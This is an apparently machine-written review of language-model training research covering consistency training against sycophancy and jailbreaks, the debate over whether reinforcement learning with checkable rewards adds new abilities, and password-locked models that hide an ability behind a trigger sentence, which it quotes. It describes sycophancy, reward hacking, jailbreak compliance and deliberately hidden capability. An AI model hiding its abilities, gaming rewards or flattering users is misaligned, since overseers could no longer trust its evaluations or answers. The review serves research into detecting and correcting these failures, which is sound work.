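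### Sycophancy as a failure of consistency

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. A model that answers a sum correctly may switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I like answer A". (Preference training is one likely source of the habit.)

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) treats this as a consistency problem because the model already gives the right answer when the remark is absent. The model only needs to learn to ignore the remark. The paper applies the same argument to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. In both cases, the model's response to the clean prompt can be the training target for the prompt with the added cue, which the paper calls the wrapped prompt. Developers then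 don't have to reuse old target responses from a weaker model or write new ones whenever their rules change.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, trains the model's output:

1. The model responds to the clean prompt.
2. The software adds the cue to make the wrapped prompt.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the first response after the wrapped prompt.

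This is close to context distillation in reverse, because here the student sees the extra text and has to ignore it.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, trains the hidden states instead, before the model has written anything. Its loss is

L(θ) = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h_0,t,l(clean)‖²

Here h_θ,t,l is the hidden state at position t and layer l in the model being trained, and h_0,t,l is the corresponding state in the original model. The average covers only the shared text at the end of the two prompts, because training on every position made the model unstable.

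A preliminary experiment suggested that matching hidden states would help. Irpan and colleagues copied the hidden states from the clean prompt into the smallest Gemma 2 model while it processed the wrapped prompt. The share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying at a single layer raised the share only to 65%.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

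The researchers trained on questions from other benchmarks and tested on MMLU. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on the same exam without suggestions:

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 48.9; 61.0 | 61.7; 61.6 | 64.0; 58.6 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 70.4; 76.9 | 80.0; 78.7 | 82.4; 77.7 |
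| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.1; 65.9 | 74.0; 66.0 | 73.3; 66.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.8; 81.4 | 79.5; 82.3 | 80.1; 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0; 90.3 | 89.2; 89.1 | 86.7; 87.8 |

ACT raised the Gemma models' resistance by about 10 to 15 points, and only the smallest model lost noticeable accuracy. Gemini, a commercial model from 2025 tested with its reasoning turned off, already resisted most suggestions. BCT raised its resistance by 3 points and lowered its accuracy by about 1 point. ACT raised its resistance by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

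The best argument for using the model's own responses is a comparison with old responses. Fine-tuning Gemini on responses written by GPT-3.5 lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but complied with when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. BCT had a much larger effect than ACT here. It lowered Gemini's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 68% to 3% on one test and from 47% to 8% on another, while ACT lowered it only to 52% and 24%.

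But BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The share it answered fell from 90% to 78% on one set and from 98% to 73% on another. These sets are small and unlike ordinary use, and the researchers left out the data that developers normally mix in to prevent such refusals. Gemini's MMLU accuracy also fell by about 5 points to 85.4%, a larger loss than in the sycophancy experiment.

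The two methods seem to work differently inside the network. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, BCT made the outputs for clean and wrapped prompts more alike, even though the hidden states for those prompts moved further apart.

### Matching other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other values inside the network. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which determines how much each position draws on earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total, which ACT compares between the clean and wrapped prompts. Attention consistency training (AttCT) instead compares the attention weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the values inside the MLP blocks,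 using cosine similarity.

Both new methods beat BCT on sycophancy. On prompts held out from training, AttCT cut the rate at which models followed a wrong suggestion to about 2% of its original level, and MLPCT cut it to 19%. ACT was best on MMLU questions with suggestions. But none of the methods solved a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic. The models had apparently learned to resist one form of cue rather than to stop agreeing with users in general.

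The internal methods also depend on where the cue appears. If it comes after all the text that the two prompts share, it can't affect the hidden states for that text, so those states are identical in both prompts and there is nothing to correct. BCT can still work because it trains the response that follows, and in one such jailbreak test it removed the effect of the cue completely. In long conversations where a user kept rejecting the model's replies, BCT nearly eliminated the frustrated tone that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 developed, while the three internal methods made the tone worse.

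Gautam and colleagues then tested whether training against one problem helped with others. In the table, "follows suggestions" is relative to the original Gemma model, and frustration is an average on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Training | Follows suggestions | Jailbreaks that succeed | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy, MLPCT | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
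| Frustration, BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against frustration taught the model to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce successful jailbreaks. In contrast, Irpan and colleagues used BCT to reduce successful jailbreaks from 76% to 11% on a Gemma 3 model of the same size. The two tests were probably not equivalent, since Gautam and colleagues measured a rate of only 49% before training. Both studies trained only the attention blocks, but Gautam and colleagues used LoRA, while Irpan and colleagues adjusted the original weights. BCT's success against jailbreaks may depend heavily on such details.

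### Entrenching a bad habit

In the potassium example, the model trained itself on its own mistake. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether the same thing happens with bad behaviour. The two researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters so that each acquired one of four flaws:

- **Reward hacking** means exploiting a weakness in a test instead of doing the task.
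- **Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behaviour that a model picks up from narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on an irrelevant clue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review.
- **Sycophancy** came from about 20 examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. Afterwards the models also confirmed wrong answers.

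They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Besides BCT and ACT, there were five methods in which the flawed model wrote its own labels, for example by choosing its most confident response out of three, revising a draft, or keeping only answers that agreed across different answer formats. The last two columns give the average change in the rate of the flaw, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters:

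| Flaw | Runs in which it weakened, all methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy usually increased, although the increase under BCT was not statistically reliable. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces whatever behaviour is already stable. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Africa and Mani roughly measured this variation by comparing the responses of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The difference was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

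Their explanation for the conflict with Irpan and colleagues is that ordinary models usually respond well to clean prompts, so there is good behavior to copy, whereas their own models were already sycophantic. This fits the methods in which the model labels prompts itself. It fits BCT and ACT less well, because the clean prompt in their published example asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. The results for BCT and ACT also need caution because the models trained with them averaged only 26% and 28% on MMLU, according to the appendix, and guessing would get 25%. A model may stop exploiting tests simply because it has lost most of its abilities.

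Several design choices affected the outcome:

- **The starting model.** With the five self-labelling methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in models built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In those built on the instruction-tuned version, it fell by 0.2.
- **Selecting responses.** When the model trained on its single most probable response to each prompt, with no scoring or selection, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. It rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five self-labelling methods. But the sampling settings differed too, and only one of these differences from plain self-training was statistically reliable.
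- **The source of the labels.** Replacing some labels with ones from a model of the same size without the flaw reduced reward hacking further. Labels from a much larger model made the training less effective.
- **Size.** In 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, but these were exploratory runs with one random seed for each setting.

Africa and Mani also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. In the first case, choosing from more candidates makes the flaw more common still. In the experiments, the score was mostly weakly related to the flaw. Reward hacking fell about as much when the model trained on a single response as when it trained on the best of many, so most of the improvement seems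 to have come from fine-tuning on self-written text rather than from selection.

These experiments show that consistency training can strengthen a flaw that a model already has. They do not show that BCT would make a finished assistant more sycophantic, because the flaws were artificial and the instruction-tuned Llama barely changed. Irpan and colleagues agree that the method assumes good behaviour on clean prompts, which is why they filtered their jailbreak data. The case for consistency training is therefore strongest when someone has checked the clean responses, but checking them adds back some of the work avoided by not writing labels. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable bad habits first and testing for them again after consistency training.

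### Differences that should change the response

Someone also has to decide which differences between prompts the model should ignore. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) gives examples of differences that should not affect the answer and others that should. An explanation of a company's policies or a product warranty should contain the same information however someone asks for it. Someone who asks where to study for a master's degree in AI should get similar suggestions whether they mention being a boy or a girl. But medical guidance should account for age or pregnancy, and a tutor should adapt to what a student already knows.

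A user's stated expertise should sometimes change the model's response and sometimes not. A physician who asks about a drug may want a more technical explanation than a patient, but the drug's interactions with other medicines are the same for both. If a user claims to be a mathematician and gives the wrong answer to a sum, the claim should not change the model's answer, but if the same user says that a proof has an error in its third step, the model has good reason to recheck that step. Training on pairs that always call for the same response could teach the model to ignore the user's expertise in all of these cases.

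One of Africa and Mani's training pairs shows how hard it is to decide what a model should ignore in a prompt. The clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Ignoring the addition may be right for an emergency fund, but for most other savings a financial adviser would need to know it. BCT can also remove behavior that some users want. After Gautam and colleagues used it to stop a model from taking on Hitler's persona when given facts about his life, the model no longer took on any of the 44 personas they tested, including Shakespeare and Marie Curie, whom a teacher might want students to interview.

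Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. Testing for this requires a second set of prompt pairs, in which the added remark should change the response. The trained model should respond to those remarks as well as it did before training.

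## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Consistency training can entrench a mistake because the model supplies its own targets. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no targets, because a program checks each answer. It is a standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In basic RLVR, the only correct solutions the model sees are ones it wrote itself, so researchers disagree about whether the training can teach it anything new.

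### One update

Most of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that GEPA's designers compared with prompt search, or a variant of it. One update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software works out each answer's advantage, which shows how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
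4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of above-average answers become more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65. A rare success therefore gets a stronger push than a common one.

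PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a second network of about the same size to estimate what score to expect. As Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, explain, the group's average makes that network unnecessary, which saves a lot of memory. The method also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, training maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ within the given range. If c is 0.2, a token in a right answer gains nothing more once it has become 1.2 times as probable.

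If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a problem contributes nothing to the update, although the model has most to learn on the hardest problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 85% of groups. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, they are all wrong in more than 99% of groups.

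A model might still learn to solve problems that it never solved in training, if what it learns from easier problems carries over to them.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, then

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

Suppose that a base model solves every problem in a test 2% of the time. After training, it solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others:

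| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt. But given enough attempts, the base model can solve every problem in the test, while the trained model can no longer solve half of them. More attempts hardly help the trained model, because it is already nearly certain to solve any problem it can solve at all.

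The base model's 87% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 answers is right. A programmer with tests can do this, but someone who asks because they don't know the answer usually can't.

Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score 0.1% on one attempt, 23% on 256 attempts and 64% on 1,024.

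### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found curves that cross in this way when they compared base models with versions trained by RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested several model families on tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each model had hundreds of attempts.

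The base models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that at most 1% of the problems in AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a selection from the MATH competition set, were solved only by the trained model, even with up to 1,024 samples. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already write them. They read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems to rule out lucky guesses.

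They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions within its existing range and often narrows that range. The six RLVR algorithms they compared gave similar results. Distillation, which here means fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range. This fits how the update works, because a teacher can supply a method the student would never have tried.

The update may also explain why the range narrows. Suppose a model solves a problem by one valid method 20% of the time and by another 1% of the time. A group of eight answers will include the common method 83% of the time and the rare one only 8% of the time, so training mostly reinforces the common method. Because probabilities add up to 1, making the common method more likely may make the rare one less likely. Losing the rare method does no harm on this problem, but the model may then fail another problem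 where the common method doesn't work.

Some researchers have changed the training to prevent this loss. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train for the best of K answers instead of the average answer. An answer earns credit for how much it improves, on average, on the best of K − 1 others from its group. With groups of eight and K set to 4, a right answer earns full credit if it is the only one in its group and 0.57 if there is one other. If six answers are right, none earns credit, because any three of the others would include a right one. The method then subtracts a baseline to reduce random variation. On five mathematics benchmarks, it gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average pass@256 5.2% higher than an earlier method that also trained for the best of several answers.

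Kim and colleagues instead look for weights whose reward changes little when the weights are slightly disturbed. They report higher pass@256 on mathematics with no loss of single-attempt accuracy. These improvements suggest that some of the narrowing comes from the training objective and how the weights are updated, and can be avoided while still learning from checked answers.

### Random rewards and sampling without training

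If RLVR mostly brings out an existing ability, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers.

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. They seem to have strengthened its existing habit of writing code as part of its reasoning without running it. Clipping may explain how, because it favors whatever the model already tends to do. With c at 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, while a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

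The same rewards often did little or nothing for models from the Llama and OLMo families. The result is therefore strong evidence of elicitation in Qwen models, whose existing habits happened to be useful, but it does not show that the content of the reward is unimportant in general. Someone who tests a new reward only on Qwen models could credit it with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

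Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the benefit without changing the weights. Their method, power sampling, favours complete answers that are likely under the base model by raising each answer's probability to a power. Suppose a model writes the correct solution 3% of the time and each of 97 different wrong ones 1% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power makes the correct solution 81 times as likely as any single wrong one, so its chance rises from 3% to 46%. If a wrong solution had been the most likely, power sampling would have favoured it instead.

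Yang cites two more similar results. Training a model only to be more certain reproduced much of the gain from RLVR, and training on a single example recovered most of the gain from a full data set. In all of these cases, the training provides too little information for the gains to come mainly from learning new mathematics.

### Twenty released models

Yue and colleagues left open what happens when this training starts from models that already reason at length, as it usually does today. Yang compared 20 released RLVR models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they came from. Each model wrote eight answers to every problem in two physics sets and two mathematics sets, under fixed token limits.

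The limits matter because a reasoning model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero. Yang therefore separates a change in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the gain from answering within the limit more often.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often once the model has finished.
- **Reach** is what the trained model scores on problems where its starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus what the starting model scores on problems where the trained model did the same.

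Outside the problems that count towards reach, the score is the finishing rate f times the accuracy q of finished answers. With 0 for the starting model and 1 for the trained one,

finishing = (f₁ − f₀) × q₁
reliability = f₀ × (q₁ − q₀)

Suppose training raises the finishing rate from 60% to 90% and the accuracy of finished answers from 50% to 60%. The score rises from 30% to 54%. Of those 24 points, 6 come from higher accuracy at the original finishing rate, and 18 come from finishing more often at the new accuracy.

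With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the gains and losses. Yang selected problems where a trained model finished more often and scored higher than its starting model at the 4,000-token limit, then tested both models on fresh samples. The trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens, so they evidently knew enough to solve most of these problems but needed a higher token limit.

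The picture changes at the limit under which each model was trained. These are the average changes on the main physics set, in percentage points:

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose starting models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| The other sixteen | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All twenty | +1.7 | +2.6 |

The gain in reach averaged only 0.3 points across the twenty, and no model gained more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by drawing more samples from the starting model or reading the solutions. Only five turned out to be real physics that the starting model had failed to do. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts.

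To see where the reliability came from, Yang took 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of its eight attempts and had a language model look for the step that made a trained model's solution right. On 12 of them, the right and wrong solutions differed only in the form of the answer or the grading, so some of the measured reliability comes from presentation. On the other 28, the language model found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's samples. In 17 cases, even the starting model's wrong solutions contained the step but did not carry it through.

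Eight samples are few for judging what a model can't do, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Yang's subtraction cancels much of this noise, since bad luck affects both models. But the subtraction would also give a trained model zero net reach if it gained ten problems and lost ten others. Eight samples per problem are also too few to repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison at hundreds of attempts.

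The definition of reach also leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once. In the 16 pairs where Yang examined this, such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most models and a third where the token limit was tight. The starting models solved fewer than half of those problems when given 64,000 tokens. Counting all of them as new would raise reach above 2 points for only one model, to 6.7 points.

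Yang is the study's only author, and language models read most of the solutions. The main physics set also left out problems that another model never solved, which limits how much reach it could reveal, but a harder set without this filter gave a maximum of 1.8 points. The results are good evidence that RLVR rarely adds much in mathematics and physics, though distillation had already improved the models tested, which may have left less for RLVR to add.

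### Evidence for new abilities

Those who disagree point out that most of these training runs were short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. A drift penalty like InstructGPT's normally keeps a model near its starting point, so they periodically reset the reference model to let the trained model move further. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many answers it wrote.

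Yang's twenty models included a later version with 3,000 total training steps. At its training limit of about 8,000 tokens, its whole physics gain came from finishing more of its answers, and it reliably solved at most three problems that the starting model had got wrong eight times out of eight. But it also accounts for two of the five real physics wins, and its reach would be 6.7 points by the broader count. Yang did not test code or puzzles, so both studies can be right if long training extends a model's range on tasks the model rarely saw before but adds little in mathematics.

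Cai and colleagues addressed the problem of groups with no right answer. Their curriculum has three stages:

1. The model attempts each training problem 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A teacher writes solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's range, half of them rarely solved and half never solved. The model trains on these solutions by supervised fine-tuning.
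3. GRPO then trains the model on problems chosen to include enough that it can sometimes solve.

After three rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points higher than for the five starting models. With plain RLVR, it was 0.5 points lower. That small average hides large differences:

| Model and test, pass@256 | Start | Plain RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |
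| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

Plain RLVR did what Yue and colleagues would predict in the first two rows, but in the third it tripled the score at 256 attempts and beat the curriculum.

The low starting scores make these gains hard to interpret. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on its first attempt. In Yang's tests, smaller reasoning models finished more than 90% of their MATH-500 answers within about 16,000 tokens and got at least 85% of the finished ones right. Many answers in Cai and colleagues' tests were therefore probably cut off or marked wrong for their format, and training could raise pass@256 just by teaching the model to finish its answers in the expected format.

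The teacher's solutions also complicate the result, because they bring in outside information. Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, plain RLVR and the full curriculum, so their results don't show how much the fine-tuning would have achieved alone. The study is stronger evidence that the curriculum improves on plain RLVR than that learning from checks alone can extend a model's range.

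Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a reason why a model might learn to solve problems that it never solved during training. If a problem takes M steps and the chances of getting each one right are independent, then

P(whole problem) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the overall rate becomes 17%. The model can practise each step on easier problems, where the checker finds right answers, and then combine the steps.

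To test this, they used four invented algebraic systems, so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, for 100 GRPO steps, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The product of the success rates on single operations predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. After training, the models could solve longer problems that they had seemed unable to solve. They also got worse at some skills, because training maximizes the average reward and can lower performance on one kind of problem to raise it on another.

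Gains carried over much less in Yang's own training experiment. Repeated practice on 60 hard physics problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not help with 293 other hard problems. This may be because the longer algebra problems were made entirely of operations in the training data, while two physics problems may share little beyond their general subject. Yang's training was also short, with at most 60 updates.

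A formal specification is a mathematically precise statement of what a program should do. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write such specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. (Haocheng Wang led this work and Zhilin Wang led the algebra experiment.) The team first fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 19,500 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks. On 300 test problems, the share solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 4.5% to 18.7% after fine-tuning and to 65.7% after reinforcement learning.

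The lead held up with many more samples. The fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the model with reinforcement learning solved 88.2% within 8. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. That difference is too lopsided to be chance, and it is the reverse of Yue and colleagues' result.

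The reward's partial credit probably helped. A specification that did not compile earned 0.1, one that compiled but failed to run on the tests earned 0.2, and one that passed every check earned 1. In 37% of the groups of specifications, no answer passed, so the model would have learned nothing from them with a right-or-wrong reward. With partial credit, 88% of those groups still had better and worse answers to learn from. In about 40% of each training batch, the model also had to repair a failed attempt using compiler messages or a judging model's comments, which give much more information than a right-or-wrong score.

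The comparison is with the fine-tuned model, not the original Qwen model. The fine-tuned model may have been easy to beat at 256 attempts, because Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers. But the original model got only 14.3% with four attempts, so it seems unlikely to have done better than the fine-tuned one. Some of the gain could also come from learning to satisfy the language models that served as judges. However, expert reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications, and pass@1 rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that compares specifications with experts' versions. This result is the hardest on this side of the dispute to explain as elicitation alone.

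### What the two sides disagree about

Few dispute that plain RLVR in mathematics greatly improves a model's success on the first attempt, but often improves it little, or lowers it, when the model gets hundreds of attempts. The average result for plain RLVR in Cai and colleagues' own comparison fits this pattern.

Most of the studies that found a wider range changed the conditions by training for longer, adding a teacher's solutions, or giving partial credit on a task the model was bad at. Base models are trained on a lot of mathematics, so they plausibly already contain most of the useful methods. Their training data probably includes far fewer Lean specifications. This would explain why results from mathematics do not carry over well to other tasks, though no one has compared the two kinds of task under the same training.

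Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Each study treats a problem as beyond a model if the model fails it in some number of attempts, and the numbers are very different. Yang uses 8, the algebra study 128, Cai and colleagues 256, and Yue and colleagues up to 1,024. The table gives the chance that a problem will look unsolvable although the model does sometimes solve it:

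| True success rate | 8 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 92% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 77% | 36% |

The five-step problem that the model solves 0.24% of the time shows how this leads to opposite conclusions. The algebra study counts a model as incapable if its success rate is below about 2.3%, so raising the rate to 17% counts as creating a new ability. But the original model would solve the problem within 1,024 attempts 92% of the time, so Yue and colleagues would count it as solvable from the start. Both sides could accept these figures, and Wang and colleagues concede that RLVR may add no new knowledge. They base their claim on the model's new ability to combine its skills reliably.

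The five-step case is elicitation under the definition of latent ability used here, which includes abilities that appear only with more samples. The definition is less informative for longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 100 independent steps about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The second model can't do any step that the first couldn't, but only the second is useful for the task. "Elicitation" describes the change well when a base model already solves a mathematics problem once in fifty attempts, but calling the ability to complete a hundred-step task latent gives very little information about how useful the model was before training.

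## Password-locked models: testing whether training finds a hidden ability

The dispute over RLVR is hard to settle because nobody knows how much a base model can do beyond what it has already shown. Elicitation methods are hard to evaluate for the same reason. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 20% to 45%, then 45% may be the most the model could do, or the model may have been capable of 80% all along.

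Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability of known size. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it did not. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. It doesn't help solve the problem, so a password-locked model is an extreme and deliberate case of prompt sensitivity.

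### Building and scoring a locked model

The paper defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. If the task is to translate French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

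The researchers made most of their locked models in three steps:

1. They obtained good answers to a set of problems, usually from a capable model with 7 billion parameters. For some tasks, they first trained a copy of that model to improve its answers.
2. They trained a less capable model to imitate good answers. It learned to make a real attempt at each problem, but its answers were often wrong.
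3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the capable model on both kinds of answer.

The training set for the third step was

{(x, y_weak)} ∪ {(password + x + password, y_strong)}

where x is a problem, y_weak is the less capable model's answer and y_strong is the good answer. In 80% of the prompts paired with weak answers, the researchers added a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This taught the model to respond to one particular sentence and ignore other odd ones.

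They used four main tasks:

| Task | Locked model | Source of weak answers | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | 3,837 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | 12,500 |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | 3,726 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion | 15,439 |

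Each locked model has two known scores, one with the password and one without. The success of an elicitation method is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

Suppose a locked model gets 40% of problems right with the password and 10% without it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 37%, it has recovered 27 of the 30 points between those scores, or 90% of the hidden ability. The researchers used separate problems for locking, elicitation and testing, so a model could not score well by remembering answers.

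### How many demonstrations it takes

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, called demonstrations. GPT-4 generated the demonstrations for programming and mathematics, since an auditor would not have the locked model's own best answers.

A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the three tasks that call for a long answer, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU required more because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize.

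These small numbers count demonstrations, not the amount of training. When there was only one demonstration, the model trained on it 256 to 1,024 times, and the researchers chose the number of repetitions that gave the best average score on the test problems. An auditor would need other problems with known answers to make that choice. Still, one worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly all of the recovered ability.

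Training recovered only part of the model's ability to explain a program's mistake. The demonstrations were reference explanations, which were worse than the answers the locked model had learned from. Those answers had been improved by a form of reinforcement learning. When the researchers used these improved answers as demonstrations instead, training recovered almost all of the ability.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability. Locked models trained on answers from LLaMA 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than LLaMA 7B but often scored far below their results with the password. More of these demonstrations did not close the gap. A likely explanation is that LLaMA 7B's errors were hard to learn in full, but the locked models learned enough of them to lower their scores. This limit matters when a model is better at a task than anyone who could write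 demonstrations for it.

Some of the recovery happened because fine-tuning damaged the lock. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's answers raised its score, even though those answers were no better than the ones it already gave. The gain was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was largest after much longer training, so it doesn't explain the main results.

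Solved examples in the prompt did not have the same effect. Greenblatt and colleagues tried few-shot prompts, guesses at the password and some simple jailbreaks. The conference version of the paper reports that only prompts with wording very close to the password raised the score. For MMLU, they had trained the model to give weak answers even after a solved example. They had not done this for MATH, but few-shot prompts failed there too.

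### Demonstrations from a different subject

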